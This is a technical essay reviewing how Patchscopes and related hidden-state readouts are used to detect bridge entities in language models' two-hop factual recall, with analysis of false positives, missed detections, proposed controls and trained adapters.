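In the correct group, the hidden state at "is" must contain the information needed for "Yoko Ono" by the final layer, at least for the first token of her name. The readout found the answer entity in 71 to 86% of these cases. Biran and colleagues attribute the misses to approximations in decoding a hidden state, which seems right, since the models gave the correct answer in all of these cases.

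The results for the incorrect group are more puzzling, because the readout produced the correct answer in 33 to 65% of cases even though the model had answered incorrectly in the source run. This could happen in at least two ways, which have opposite implications for that run.

The model could have computed the correct answer without ranking it first. For example, it might have given "Yoko" a probability of 20% and another name 30%. The researchers always take the most probable token as the model's answer, so they would count this case as incorrect. But if the inserted vector carries such a strong second candidate, the decoding run, which samples thousands of texts, will almost certainly produce "Yoko Ono". The readout would then be correct about the hidden state, and the model would have completed both hops without giving the result as its answer.

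Alternatively, the model might never have retrieved Yoko Ono. The vector at "is" could have contained John Lennon and the relation "spouse" at a layer too late for the model to complete the lookup. The additional layers of the decoding run may then have completed the second hop, which would make the readout a false positive. Biran and colleagues found evidence that extra layers can help in this way. When a query fails, moving a late hidden state back to an earlier layer of the same prompt often produces the right answer.

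The answer entity's decoding rate is 15 to 38 points higher in the correct group, depending on the model. Part of this difference comes from the method itself, however. The insertion layers include the end of the model, where the decoder converts the vector into a next-token prediction. A vector taken from the last layers and inserted there will usually produce the first token of the answer the model was about to output, which is right in the correct group and wrong in the incorrect group.

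The readout also found the bridge entity at the last token in 25 to 75% of cases. In the correct groups, it first became decodable there 5 to 11 layers later than at the end of the starting entity. Biran and colleagues take this as further evidence for a sequential computation, where the model works out John Lennon at "Imagine" and attention then carries that information to "is". The delay fits this account well, but it would also occur if attention carried the song title and the relation to the last token and the decoder turned them into Lennon, since moving that information also takes layers.

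Some of the averages in the table don't fit the sequential account well. If the model brings John Lennon to the last token and then looks up his spouse there, Lennon should become decodable at that position before Ono. On average, the bridge entity does come first in the correct groups of Llama 2 7B and the two Pythia models. In those of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, the answer entity comes first, by 1.3, 0.8 and 4.5 layers. The averages for the two entities come from different sets of cases, because the readout often finds only one of them, so they don't show that the order is reversed within a single query. But Liu and colleagues do find such reversals in a substantial share of individual queries.

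### The pathway from early to late layers

From these results, Biran and colleagues infer a pathway with four stages. They did not obtain all of their evidence for it with Patchscopes.

| Stage | Where it happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model works out John Lennon | "Imagine", early layers | Patchscopes |
| Information about him moves to the last token | From "Imagine" to "is", mostly middle layers | Attention knockout, vocabulary projection, Patchscopes |
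| The model works out Yoko Ono | "is", middle to upper layers | Patchscopes |
| "Yoko" becomes the predicted token | "is", upper layers | Vocabulary projection |

For the last stage, they examined what each attention and MLP step adds to the hidden state at the last token. They converted each addition into scores for the vocabulary tokens, as the logit lens does for whole hidden states, and checked whether the top-scoring token matched the one the model then wrote. In the correct groups, at least one MLP addition matched in 18 to 69% of cases, and at least one attention addition matched in 10 to 29%. The first match came on average between layers 20 and 33 in the five smaller models, and between layers 56 and 68 in Llama 3 70B, well after the answer had become decodable. They conclude that the MLP steps do more than attention to promote the predicted token, though attention matches often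 enough that the model may use several routes.

The pathway also offers an explanation for failures, which gives the paper its title. A model has a fixed number of layers, and if different layers store different facts, the second hop can succeed only if the later layers contain the fact it needs. If the model identifies John Lennon too late, the remaining layers may be unable to supply his spouse. Biran and colleagues support this by comparing when each stage happens in correct and incorrect cases. They report that in incorrect cases the entities generally become decodable later, while the information moves to the last token earlier.

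The bridge entity at "Imagine" becomes decodable later in the incorrect group in four of the six models, and earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, so "generally" is a bit strong. The delay is negligible in Llama 2 7B, at 0.2 layers, and largest in Llama 3 8B, at three layers, the model whose stages the paper charts in its main text. The timing in the table is therefore only weak evidence that models fail because they find the bridge entity too late, and the case for that explanation depends much more on back-patching.

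The claims that the model works out the bridge entity at "Imagine" in early layers, and about which layers work out the answer, rest on Patchscopes alone. If decoders often supply these entities themselves, both claims are doubtful, even if every percentage in the table is accurate. The claim that information travels from "Imagine" to the last token is better supported, because Biran and colleagues also blocked attention between the two positions and found that this can change the output. But this doesn't show that the information is about John Lennon, because any route to the right answer, including a memorised link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, has to use the song title.

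The paper tests for the bridge entity at both positions but reports results for the answer entity only at the last token. The hidden state at "Imagine" could already contain Yoko Ono. If she were decodable there as early as John Lennon, the second hop might not take place at the last token, and attention might just copy the answer there. Decoding her at "is" can't rule this out, because she would appear there in either case.

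The table gives each rate separately, so it doesn't show how many queries follow the whole pathway. In Llama 3 8B, the readout found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46% of correct cases and the answer at "is" in 74%. The share of correct cases with both could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 46%, depending on how much the two overlap. For Llama 3 70B, the same calculation gives 49% to 63%. The remaining correct answers might follow the same pathway without the readout detecting it, or the model might reach them in some other way. Biran and colleagues describe this pathway as a prominent one and expect that others exist.

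## When the decoder supplies the bridge entity itself

In the first stage of the pathway, the model identifies John Lennon at "Imagine", so his name must come from the source run. But the decoding run can also produce the name by itself. It can guess the name by chance, mention Lennon while describing the song, use a familiar association, or recover the query from the hidden state and answer it. In all of these cases Lennon is decodable, but the readout is not evidence that he was present in the source run.

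### Luck over thousands of texts

Under the scoring rule of Biran and colleagues, one match is enough among the 96 texts for a source layer, or the 3,072 for a position, in a 32-layer model. Let $p$ be the probability that one text names the bridge entity by chance. If $n$ texts were independent, they would all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one false match would be

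$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Chance match per text | Per source layer, 32-layer model (96 texts) | Per position, 32-layer model (3,072 texts) | Per position, Llama 3 70B (19,200 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 26% | 85% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2% | 46% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 95% | almost 100% |

The readout found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46% of the correct cases for Llama 3 8B. If the texts were independent, a chance match in one of every 5,000 texts would be enough to produce this figure from vectors with no information about the entity.

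However, the texts are far from independent. Each layer only adds something to the vector it receives, so the vectors from layers 8 and 9 are usually similar, and the decoder will tend to produce similar texts from them. The three samples for each insertion also come from the same probability distribution. Chance matches will therefore cluster in a few queries. Suppose the decoder names the bridge entity in 2% of the texts for one query in twenty and never for the others. The average is still one text in 1,000, but at most 5% of queries can have a false match, instead of 95%. If all the texts for a query matched or missed together, only 0.1% of queries would have one. We therefore can't use the formula to estimate how many of the published successes are due to chance. Someone has to measure the share of queries with a false match, because it can be high even when few texts contain one.

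Li and colleagues estimated the contribution of luck in a different task, reading invented facts about people from a model's hidden states. They asked a model the same questions 32 times without any hidden state, once for each insertion layer that the Patchscope had used, and counted a question as correct if any of the 32 answers was. The model got a person's favourite sport right in 19% of cases and the favourite board game in 19%, compared with 3% and 0% in their single-attempt test. The Patchscope scored 24% and 27%, so most of its success on these two attributes could be luck. The dependence between attempts matters a lot, since 32 independent attempts at 3% each would have given 62%. However, the 3% is only a rough estimate because the dataset has just 72 people.

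The matching rule can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues found that an apparent success for one model was a correct answer that appeared by chance inside a longer word. A rule that allows such matches would count a text about a princess as naming Prince, the performer of "Purple Rain".

Liu and colleagues warn that texts from early source layers can be noisy and "may spuriously overlap with entities of interest". In their unfiltered results, the answer to three-hop questions becomes decodable at the starting entity at layer 2.6 on average, in both GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Neither model is likely to have chained three facts by then. They therefore also report results after filtering the texts by sentence similarity, and in these results later entities in a chain tend to appear at deeper layers. Such a filter may remove incoherent text, but it has no obvious way to detect a fluent sentence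 in which the decoder has supplied the entity.

The simplest control for luck is to run the decoding prompt without inserting a vector and count how often "John Lennon" appears in the same number of texts. This test is lenient because a vector for any song could steer the decoder towards famous musicians. A stricter control inserts the vector from an unrelated query of the same type, such as one about "Thriller", and counts how often Lennon's name appears.

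An even simpler version needs no new texts. The researchers could search the 3,072 existing texts for "Imagine" for the performers of other songs in the dataset. If Lennon appears for 46% of his songs and a randomly chosen wrong performer appears for 3%, luck explains few of Lennon's appearances. This comparison preserves all the dependence between texts, so the researchers don't have to estimate $p$ or the number of effectively independent texts.

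### A description of the song

If the decoder describes the song and mentions Lennon as its performer, it does so because it associates him with this song in particular. His name would therefore probably pass the comparison with wrong performers.

The Syria prompt makes such texts likely because it is designed to elicit a description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this type of prompt on the names of 200 very popular and 200 obscure entities. For Vicuna models, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five source layers and then slowly less similar, and results were much better for popular entities. The source prompts contained only a name, so the decoder described the entity without being asked a question about it. A description of a song often names its performer, and one of a novel often names its author. The prompt's three worked examples also all mention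 a place or nationality (the Middle East, American, South Korean), which could be one reason Yang, Kassner and colleagues decoded countries more often than years.

The experimenter can test for this with a source prompt that contains only the starting entity, reading its last token with the same layers and number of samples. A phrase like "the song Imagine" would be fairer than "Imagine" alone, which is also an ordinary verb. If Lennon appears about as often as he does for the full query, the words "performer of" make no difference to the readout, so the readout isn't evidence that the model carried out the first hop in response to the query.

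That result would remove the reason for saying that the model identified Lennon because the query was about the performer. It would not prove that the decoder supplied the name, though. The model may retrieve Lennon whenever the title appears, in which case the vector would encode him whatever the query, and that information could still help the model answer.

A related control keeps the starting entity and changes the first relation. For example, the query "The founder of the record label of Imagine is" has Apple Records as its bridge entity. If "performer of" matters, Lennon should appear less often for this query than for the original one, and Apple Records more often. When Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues changed the relation, the logit lens score of the bridge entity fell in most cases. The logit lens has no further layers that could look up a performer, so this is fairly good evidence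 that the relation already affects the hidden state. It is weaker evidence that the model has identified one entity, since even a slight drop in the score counts as a success.

Even if the Patchscope passed both tests, the decoder could still be inferring the performer from the song and a trace of "performer of" in the patched hidden state. The name would then depend on the relation, just as it would if the source run had identified the performer.

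### Purple broccoli

The decoder can also write something familiar when the hidden state contains something else. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, test this with objects in unusual colours:

1. Run the model on "Here is a purple broccoli" and save the hidden state at "broccoli".
2. Insert it at the "x" in "The color of x is green or purple?"
3. Count the readout as faithful if the answer is purple. Repeat with the two colours in the other order and average, in case the model favours one position.

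To choose the colours, they counted how often each one occurs with the object in a sample of RedPajama, a public corpus built to resemble the training data of the first Llama models. They took the most frequent colour as the usual one and put the second most frequent in the source prompt. They then compared objects for which the model, given no context, clearly prefers the usual colour with objects for which it has no such preference.

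The four models were chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B. In all of them, faithfulness was lower for objects with a preferred colour, by 18.84% on average, with a range of 11.84% to 28.47% across models. Although the question offered only two colours, Llama 3 8B gave the stated colour for these objects in only 23% of cases, and Qwen3 4B, which scored highest, did so in 48%.

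The corpus counts explain only part of this preference. For Llama 3.2 1B, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two colours' frequencies multiplied the odds of a preference by about nine. But the gap separated the two groups of objects only moderately well, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gong and colleagues correct for the preference by subtracting what the decoder would write without the hidden state. They run a second prompt, $T^*$, that has the word "broccoli" in place of the "x" and no insertion. If $l(y \mid T)$ is the score of token $y$ with the inserted vector and $l(y \mid T^*)$ its score without, the corrected probabilities are

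$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,l(y \mid T) - \alpha\,l(y \mid T^*)\big].$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "green" is three points ahead of "purple" without the vector and only one point ahead with it. The vector has moved the decoder towards purple, but not enough to change the answer. With $\alpha = 1$, purple's lead becomes $2 \times (-1) - (-3) = 1$, and the answer switches to purple.

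In the more stable of two variants, the correction raised the share of faithful colour readouts from 23% to 56% in Llama 3 8B and from 37% to 49% in Llama 2 7B. The relative improvement of up to 33% reported in the abstract seems to be a gain in percentage points, since the rate for Llama 3 8B more than doubled.

A vector with no colour information could also produce this improvement, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. If an unrelated vector made the decoder indifferent between the two colours, the same calculation would give purple a lead of $2 \times 0 - (-3) = 3$. The correction helps purple whenever a vector makes the decoder less inclined towards green. The main tests of the correction use only objects whose stated colour is the unusual one, so any push away from the usual answer will tend to help. Repeating the test with the vector for "broccoli" from a sentence that mentions no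 colour would show how much of the gain comes from "purple".

The first result, before the correction, is harder to dismiss. It shows that decoders often give the familiar answer instead of the one in the source text, at least when the decoding prompt offers both. This preference causes an error when the source text describes purple broccoli and the decoder answers green. It would be easy to miss in two-hop studies, where a decoder that favors the usual performer of "Imagine" gives the right answer and is scored as a success.

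The decoding prompt can also suggest the kind of answer, leaving the decoder to supply the answer itself. In an example from Li and colleagues, the hidden state comes from a text about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin. With a decoding prompt for the official currency, the Patchscope produced the dirham of the United Arab Emirates. Slightly different wordings produced text about Philippine and Dominican pesos. This test used a single source layer, and trying every insertion layer might have produced the right currency. But an experimenter who accepted a match from any layer would not see how many other currencies the readout had produced.

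For "Imagine", the corresponding correction would compare the Syria prompt with the inserted vector to the same prompt ending in the word "Imagine". Subtracting the second result from the first would remove whatever the decoder associates with the title and leave the contribution of the rest of the query. The drawback of this proposal is that if the source run had identified Lennon, the subtraction would also remove much of the evidence for him, because the title alone suggests him.

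### Reconstructing the query

A hidden state also carries information about the text that produced it, which may be enough for the decoder to answer the question without using anything the source model worked out. To test this, Li and colleagues trained T5-Base, a small language model, on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from a single hidden state. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B the reconstructed text and a question, such as which company developed the product, but not the hidden state. The table compares this method with the Patchscope and with giving the model the original text.

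| Attribute | Patchscope, any insertion layer | Patchscope, one insertion layer | Reconstructed text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 31% | 11% | 44% | 82% |
| Country a food comes from | 21% | 9% | 25% | 58% |
| Athlete's position | 41% | 8% | 21% | 59% |
| Athlete's sport | 73% | 16% | 49% | 76% |
| Company behind a product | 32% | 7% | 39% | 67% |
| Star's constellation | 28% | 6% | 5% | 43% |

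The reconstruction did at least as well as the Patchscope on three of the six attributes, even though the Patchscope could succeed at any of 32 insertion layers. It clearly beat a Patchscope with one source layer and one insertion layer on every attribute except constellations. A rough copy of the input is therefore often enough to answer these questions. A Patchscope could get many of its right answers by reconstructing the input this way, though the experiment doesn't show that it does.

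At the word "Imagine", the source text so far is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine". If the decoder recovers that phrase, it has enough information to name Lennon, and even Yoko Ono, itself. Controls that remove or change the relation would not reveal that the decoder supplied these names, because they also change the phrase it recovers.

Comparing the readout with the original text doesn't help either, because the model can answer the first hop of every selected query when asked directly. The readout matters only as evidence of whether and when the source run had worked out the entity, and its accuracy alone can't establish that.

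### A decoder that lacks the fact

If the decoder's weights don't encode who performed "Imagine", it can't supply Lennon from the song title. Li and colleagues tested a decoder that lacked the relevant facts, using invented people instead of two-hop queries. They gave each of 72 people a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport, and had other language models write 500 biographies and interviews per person. The source model was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on these texts, and the decoder was the same model without the fine-tuning.

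The source prompt was "My name is" followed by the name, and the decoding prompt was, for example, "The favorite sport of x". The dataset has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit a stereotype of the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the attributes are shuffled between people, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, everything is made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives the Patchscope's accuracy.

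| Facts the source model learned | Answers counted as correct | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Stereotyped | 17% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 9% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| Shuffled | Stereotyped | 14% | 0% | 1% | 39% | 41% | 47% |
| Made up | Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first and third rows are almost the same, which means the readout gave the stereotyped answer about as often when the source model had learned something else as when it had learned the stereotype. The vector evidently contained enough of the name for the decoder to guess that Mohammad Aziz likes cricket, largely regardless of what the source model had learned about him. The contrast was even larger for countries with a trained decoder. After training on the shuffled facts, 94% of the readouts matched the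 stereotype and 3% matched what the source model had learned.

Li and colleagues also tested the reverse, pairing an ordinary source model with a decoder that had learned made-up facts about people. The Patchscope scored between 24% and 50%, although the source model had none of these facts. Some of this must be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers and the Patchscope again had many attempts. But the result shows that a substantial score doesn't require the source model to contain any of the answers.

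The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret, because the facts may have been absent from the hidden states or the Patchscope may have missed them. When prompted directly, the source model completed between 50% and 92% of the made-up facts correctly, depending on the attribute, so it had learned most of them. But it may not have recalled a favourite sport while processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna". The decoder may also be unable to spell "Zephyrball" from a vector if it has never seen the word.

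The first of these problems also limits what we can conclude from the study about two-hop queries. Identifying the performer helps the source model complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", whereas "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't call for a similar inference. The study shows that decoders sometimes supply attributes from their own knowledge, but it doesn't estimate how often they do so for bridge entities.

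The shuffled design would work well for two-hop queries. An experimenter could train a copy of the model to answer that Frank Sinatra performed "Imagine", run the two-hop query on that copy, and decode with the original model, which can readily produce either name. If the decoder wrote "Frank Sinatra" clearly more often than it did for a source model without this training, the name would have to come from the source run. If it still wrote "John Lennon", the original association would be the likely source.

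A failure to find Sinatra would be less informative, because models seem to have particular trouble chaining facts they learned in fine-tuning. The experimenter should at least check that the trained copy answers the two-hop query with Sinatra's spouse. Even a correct answer would not guarantee that the hidden state at "Imagine" encodes Sinatra, since the model could identify him at a later position.

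Using an unrelated model as the decoder avoids the fine-tuning, but that model may be unable to interpret the vector, which is a worse problem. When Li and colleagues moved hidden states from Llama to Ministral 8B through a learned mapping, the Patchscope scored at most 14% on any of the six attributes in the earlier table. It did little better within Llama when restricted to one pair of layers in the same way. A trained decoder, however, scored 41 to 84% within Llama and only 0 to 20% after the move to Ministral. A different decoder may therefore miss the bridge entity even if it knows the relevant facts.

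### Controls for two-hop readouts

Biran and colleagues report none of the controls discussed above. In their deletion test for shortcuts, they check only the model's answer and don't decode hidden states from the shortened prompts. The table lists the controls in order of how much they rule out.

| Control | Main error it exposes | What can still go wrong if the readout passes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
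| No insertion | The prompt alone leads to the name | Any related vector might produce it | Li and colleagues ran a version for invented people; a proposal for two-hop queries |
| Hidden state from an unrelated query of the same type | Luck and names typical of the topic | The decoder may look up this song's performer | Proposal; Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues changed the song with the logit lens |
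| Starting entity alone | The decoder describes the song | The decoder may answer the recovered query | Proposal |
| Same starting entity with another first relation | The name appears whatever the query asks | The decoder may answer the recovered query | Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues with the logit lens; a proposal for Patchscopes |
| Decoder that lacks the fact | The decoder makes the hop | The source model may still not use the entity | Li and colleagues for invented people; a proposal for two-hop queries |

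Liu and colleagues' Missing group seems similar to the last control. They report that when the model gets single facts wrong, the first bridge entity is also decodable with low probability. This suggests that most of their successes are not due to luck, since lucky decoding should produce names for these queries too.

It doesn't show whether the source run or the decoder run makes the hop in the successes that look genuine. The source model and the decoder have the same weights, so if the source model doesn't know the performer, the decoder doesn't either, and the entity should be hard to decode whichever run normally makes the hop. To tell which run makes it, an experimenter has to give the two runs different knowledge, as the Sinatra test does.

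### Are the percentages lower bounds?

To see when the success rates are lower bounds, as Biran and colleagues claim, let $\pi$ be the share of queries for which the source run had worked out the bridge entity. Let $s$ be the share of those queries where the readout finds it, and $f$ the share of the remaining queries where the readout names it anyway. The reported success rate is then

$$D = \pi s + (1-\pi) f.$$

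This is a lower bound on $\pi$ only if

$$(1-\pi) f \le \pi (1-s),$$

which means that there are no more false positives than misses. Accepting a match from any of 3,072 texts makes this less likely, because it reduces the misses and adds false positives.

The 46% success rate for Llama 3 8B could be lower or higher than the share of cases in which the model worked out the bridge entity. Suppose the readout finds 80% of the entities that are present. If the model had worked out the bridge entity in 55% of cases, a false positive rate of 4% among the rest would give a success rate of 46%, which would be a valid lower bound. If the model had worked it out in only 40% of cases, a false positive rate of 23% among the rest would give the same 46%, which would be too high. The paper's data can't distinguish these two cases.

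False positives can also hide a real difference between correct and incorrect answers. If $s$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the difference between their success rates is

$$D_{\text{correct}} - D_{\text{incorrect}} = (\pi_{\text{correct}} - \pi_{\text{incorrect}})(s-f).$$

A decoder that makes the hop itself can do so almost as well for entities that the source run hadn't resolved, so $f$ approaches $s$ and the difference between them disappears. This makes the nearly equal rates for the two groups in Llama 3 8B hard to interpret.

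Biran and colleagues also argue that using several techniques eases the concern, but at "Imagine" they rely on Patchscopes alone. Searching their existing texts for the wrong performers would be an easy first step in estimating $f$. This would account for matches due to luck or to names typical of the topic, but not for cases where the decoder looks up the right performer. Even a very low count would therefore not be enough to make the 46% a lower bound.

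## When the decoder misses a step that was there

In 54% of the cases Llama 3 8B answered correctly, Biran and colleagues never decoded the bridge entity at the last token of the starting entity. The model might have taken a shortcut in these cases, but the output would look the same if it had resolved "Imagine" to John Lennon and the readout had missed it.

In their results, the readout missed the answer entity at the last token in 14 to 29% of correct cases, depending on the model, even though the model went on to output that entity. The readout probably misses Lennon at "Imagine" more often, because the model never has to output his name and may not store it in a form ready for output.

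Barez and colleagues warn against a similar inference from probes, classifiers trained to predict a property from hidden states. Low accuracy can mean the property is absent or the probe isn't expressive enough to find it. A Patchscope has more ways to fail, because its output also depends on the insertion layer, the placeholder and the decoding prompt.

### Vectors that don't fit the insertion layer

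A Patchscope often inserts a vector at a layer that normally receives something quite different. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every combination of source layer and insertion layer for prompts such as "The largest city in x". They succeeded most often when both layers were in the first half of the model. Vectors from late layers did worse, which they attribute to late hidden states shifting towards predicting the next token. They suspect that the attribute is often still in the vector but harder to extract. Trying every insertion layer, as Biran and colleagues did, helps only if the decoder can read the vector at one of them.

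The length of the vector matters too. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) took a vector that represents event-handling code from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into many directions, each of which often has a recognisable meaning. When they inserted the vector at three different lengths, the model described it as a small hill, a device that reports events, and a formal meeting. They picked this example because it is striking, but the problem is general. The model writes equally fluent text when the insertion has failed, so an experimenter can't tell from a description of a hill that something went wrong.

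### What remains of the placeholder

The letter x keeps its own hidden states below the insertion layer, and every generated token after the first can attend to them. The model may then start describing the letter.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination, and it appears in their experiment on entity descriptions. They ran Vicuna 13B on each name and took the vector at the name's last token from each of the first ten layers. They then inserted each vector at the same layer during a run on the Syria prompt. The table summarises the model's descriptions for three of the names.

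| Layer | Diana, Princess of Wales | Paris Hilton | Dwayne Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wales | A type of pasta | Johnson & Johnson |
| 2 | Wales | Hilton hotels | Johnson & Johnson |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Hilton hotels | The actor and wrestler |
| 4 | A title of queens | Hilton hotels | The actor and wrestler |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | The socialite | The actor and wrestler |
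| 6 | Diana herself | The socialite | The actor and wrestler |
| 7 | Not listed | A placeholder | An abbreviation for the United States |
| 8–10 | Not listed | A variable or placeholder | A variable |

The readout doesn't identify Paris Hilton at layer 2 or layer 7, probably for different reasons. At layer 2, the model seems to have processed only "Hilton", so the readout is likely right. By layer 7, the model had already combined "Paris" and "Hilton", and since each layer only adds to the hidden state, one layer is unlikely to have erased that information. The readout at layer 7 is therefore almost certainly a false negative. This is clear only because the readout identified her at layers 5 and 6, and there is no such clue when the readout doesn't identify an entity at any layer.

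Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that contamination may also be why the Vicuna models' descriptions became less similar to Wikipedia's after layer 5. However, the source layer and the insertion layer always increased together, so the decline could also come from changes in the vectors. Keeping the insertion layer at 1 and varying only the source layer would separate the two explanations.

In two-hop studies that try every insertion layer, contamination from the placeholder x shouldn't by itself hide the bridge entity, because inserting a vector at the first layers leaves little trace of the x. Contamination becomes a problem if the vector is readable only when inserted at later layers, where the placeholder interferes.

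### Rare entities and missing names

Some poor descriptions of rare entities may be decoder errors, but others may not be false negatives, because if a model learned nothing about an entity, the vector has no information about it to decode. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted vectors from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B through a learned mapping, the descriptions generally improved for both popular and rare entities. Either the smaller model had failed to describe information that was in its vectors, or the larger model added information of its own. The method worked less well for the Pythia models, where the smaller model was already the better decoder.

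Rarity matters less in Biran and colleagues' experiments because they chose well-documented bridge entities. With a dataset of obscure people, researchers could easily mistake a low decoding rate for a failure to make the first hop.

The scoring can also cause misses. At layers 5 and 6, the text for Paris Hilton was "Socialite and television personality", which describes her without naming her. The researchers interpreted these examples by hand, but a program that searches for "Paris Hilton" would count a miss. Similarly, "an English musician and member of the Beatles" would be decent evidence of Lennon, but a search for his name would miss it.

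### Information the prompt doesn't ask for

The hidden state at "Imagine" contains the song title, its position in the sentence and probably much else. Lennon may be only a small part of it, and a decoder prompted for a description will tend to describe whatever is most strongly represented.

Success depends a lot on what the prompt asks for. In GPT-J, averaged over source layers, Ghandeharioun and colleagues recovered the phase of a substance in 92% of cases, a company's CEO in 48%, a person's father in 25% and a star's constellation in 18%. Some of these attributes are easier to guess than others; for example, there are only a few phases. But GPT-J had learned the facts in all of these cases, so the low rates mostly reflect the difficulty of extracting them from a single vector.

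Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, separate two reasons for a miss. The readout may fail to come up with the right name, or it may fail to recognise the name as a match for the hidden state. They used 2,400 sentences with an unstated intermediate concept, such as one about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon" and the concept is "black hole". Their method works in two stages:

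1. Use the J-lens, a relative of the logit lens that takes into account how a hidden state typically affects later ones, to find likely first tokens such as "black". Have the model complete each of them into a full concept, with the source text in view.
2. Give the model each candidate in a neutral prompt, record the hidden states it produces, and score how closely they match the hidden state under study.

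A case counts as a success if the right concept ranks in the top ten at any layer within a middle range. In a second version of the test, the researchers added the right concept to the list of candidates.

| Model | Method proposes the concept | Concept in top ten | Concept in top ten when supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 44% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 37% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 42% | 32% | 99% |
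| Qwen3.6 27B | 30% | 23% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 47% | 83% |

Most of the misses therefore happen because the method never generates the name as a candidate. A Patchscope might have a similar weakness, since it has to produce the name "John Lennon" from scratch. An experimenter could instead have the decoder choose between Lennon and nine other performers. This would probably reduce the misses, and the chance rate would be one in ten.

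But the high figures in the last column don't show that the models had worked out the concepts. A hidden state that contains only the clues, gravity and trapped light, would also closely match "black hole". Gong, Huang and Wang acknowledge that the models may not represent the intermediate concepts at all. When they kept the candidates fixed and swapped in the hidden state from a paired sentence about another concept, the ranking shifted towards that concept. The score therefore depends on the hidden state, but the paired sentence has different clues as well as a different concept, so the clues alone could have caused the shift.

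### Training a small adapter

An alternative to searching for a better prompt is to train the readout. Pepper and colleagues train only the mapping that the vector passes through before insertion, which they call an adapter. The language model itself stays frozen, meaning that training doesn't change its weights. Their simplest useful adapter is

$$f(h) = \alpha \, s \, \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} + b.$$

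The formula scales the vector $h$ to length 1, multiplies it by a number and adds a fixed vector $b$. The experimenter chooses the scale $s$ when reading a vector, while $\alpha$ and $b$ are learned. For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes 4,097 learned numbers in total. The training works as follows:

1. Run the model on "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics and save the vector at the end of each prompt from layer 19. Subtract the average over all topics, so that mainly the topic's own contribution remains.
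2. Have another language model write about 17 short descriptions of each topic.
3. Insert $f(h)$ into a prompt that asks for the meaning of the placeholder. Adjust $\alpha$ and $b$ so that the frozen model gives the descriptions a higher probability.

The adapter inserts the vector at layer 0, in place of the placeholder's embedding (the token's vector before any layer has processed it). Later tokens then have no earlier placeholder states to read, so this cause of misses disappears.

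The fixed vector $b$ accounted for about 85% of the improvement in prediction loss in a comparison of adapters trained on sparse autoencoder directions. When given $b$ with no hidden state, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training data. So $b$ acts much like extra prompt text, which suggests that many failures of untrained readouts come from not specifying what kind of text the model should write.

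Differences between layers may also matter less than the earlier failures suggest. A single adapter for all 32 layers did slightly better than 32 separate ones. Pepper and colleagues suggest that the layers use a fairly similar format, or that $b$ is a helpful instruction whichever layer the vector comes from.

### Bridge entities with and without training

Pepper and colleagues then tested the adapter on two-hop queries from the dataset that Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues built. One query is "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". The model answers "Athens", and the bridge entity, Plato, appears in neither the query nor the answer. They kept only queries for which Llama 3.1 8B could name the bridge entity when asked directly and could answer the full query without writing out its reasoning. This left 5,546 queries, 12% of the dataset, from which they drew 500 at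 random.

For each query, they sampled ten texts from every layer at about 20 token positions, or around 6,400 texts in total. A query counted as a success if any of these texts contained the bridge entity's name or an alias. The table also gives results for a test on Wikipedia topics that they had kept out of training. In that test, the readout had six attempts and succeeded if one of its descriptions was closer to the right topic than to any of the roughly 50,000 others.

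| Readout | Wikipedia topic identified | Bridge entity found |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 282 of 500 (56%) |
| Adapter trained on sparse autoencoder directions | 9% | 332 of 500 (66%) |
| Adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 79% | 455 of 500 (91%) |

The Wikipedia adapter found the bridge entity in 175 queries where the untrained readout did not, while the untrained readout found it in only two queries where the adapter did not. Where both succeeded, the name appeared in 4.3% of the adapter's texts and 0.4% of the untrained readout's. An untrained readout that names the entity in one text out of 260 will miss it if the experimenter samples too few texts.

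If all 175 additional successes are genuine, untrained readouts miss a large share of the bridge entities that models work out. But the adapter may also add false positives, and the test has few controls for this. The two selection criteria show that the model knows the first fact and can answer the query. Neither rules out chance successes across 6,400 texts, and the queries have not been checked for shortcuts with a deletion test.

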